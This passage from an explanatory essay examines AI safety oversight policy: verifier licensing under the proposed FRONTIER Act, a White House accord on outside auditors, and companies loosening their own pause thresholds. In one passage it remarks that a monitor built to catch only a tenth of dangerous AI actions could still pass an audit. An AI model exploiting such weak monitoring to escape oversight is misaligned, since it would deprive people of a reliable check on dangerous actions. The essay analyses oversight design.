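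The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which encourages leniency. But the department could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended a good enough fix. A verifier might therefore list every weakness it could think of to protect its licence. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms might take the job without that protection, but it would also prevent the victims of a careless review from suing the reviewer.

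Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing these organisations instead of writing technical standards into law, because the standards would soon be out of date. That is a sensible reason, but licensing leaves the hardest decision to people who do not yet have settled methods for making it. A licence does not show how many unsafe frameworks a verifier would catch, though the department could ask applicants to demonstrate this on frameworks with planted weaknesses.

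An unfavourable report would not stop a release by itself. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the plan. The bill would penalise companies that failed to hire a verifier, give it access or file reports, but it leaves later regulations to set when a company must fix a problem. If a verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the developer could then demand a hearing where the secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order".

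According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing their own auditing and transparency obligations for catastrophic risks, with the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill but dropped the verifiers in a compromise, the country would be left with an audit of compliance, and no state could require anything stronger.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that companies must also have a duty to fix what evaluators find, or the process could become a "checkbox exercise". This worry is reasonable, because few responses to outside findings have been documented so far.

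### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

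The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task slightly differently, as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Under either description, the auditors judge a system against the company's own design, so a monitor built to catch a tenth of dangerous actions works as intended if it catches a tenth.

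The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are standards to audit. That could be useful if the companies let them comment on the drafts, but an auditor who helped write a standard would be less independent when she later judged the company by it. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House's phrase about monitoring safety also goes further than the accord, and a customer who reads it could easily mistake a report on controls for a finding that the model is safe.

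### Standards that companies can lower

Companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July, grading developers with the help of a panel of independent reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached certain danger thresholds, which the panel called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

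The institute is not neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The grades reflect the reviewers' opinions about what companies ought to do. Whether a company has weakened a written promise is a much more factual question, and anyone with the old and new versions can check by comparing them.

Such a change could defeat a compliance audit. Suppose a framework says the company will pause if a model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model is close to that threshold. The company raises the threshold to 70%, and the model then scores 55%. Under the Illinois law, the company would have to publish the new framework and its justification within 30 days of the change. An auditor could then truthfully report that the company had complied. She would not have to say whether the justification was good, or that the model would have triggered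 a pause under the old rule.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold. The tasks may have turned out to be a poor measure of danger, or new safeguards may have made the old limit unnecessary. If a law forbade companies from ever weakening a threshold, they would probably promise less in the first place. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which companies could not lower. But the bill mostly lists topics that those requirements must address, so the department could satisfy it without setting any numerical limits.

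An auditor could deal with much of this by checking each model against both the current framework and the one in force when its training began. If the model passes only the current framework, she should say so, and the company can explain why the old promise no longer made sense.
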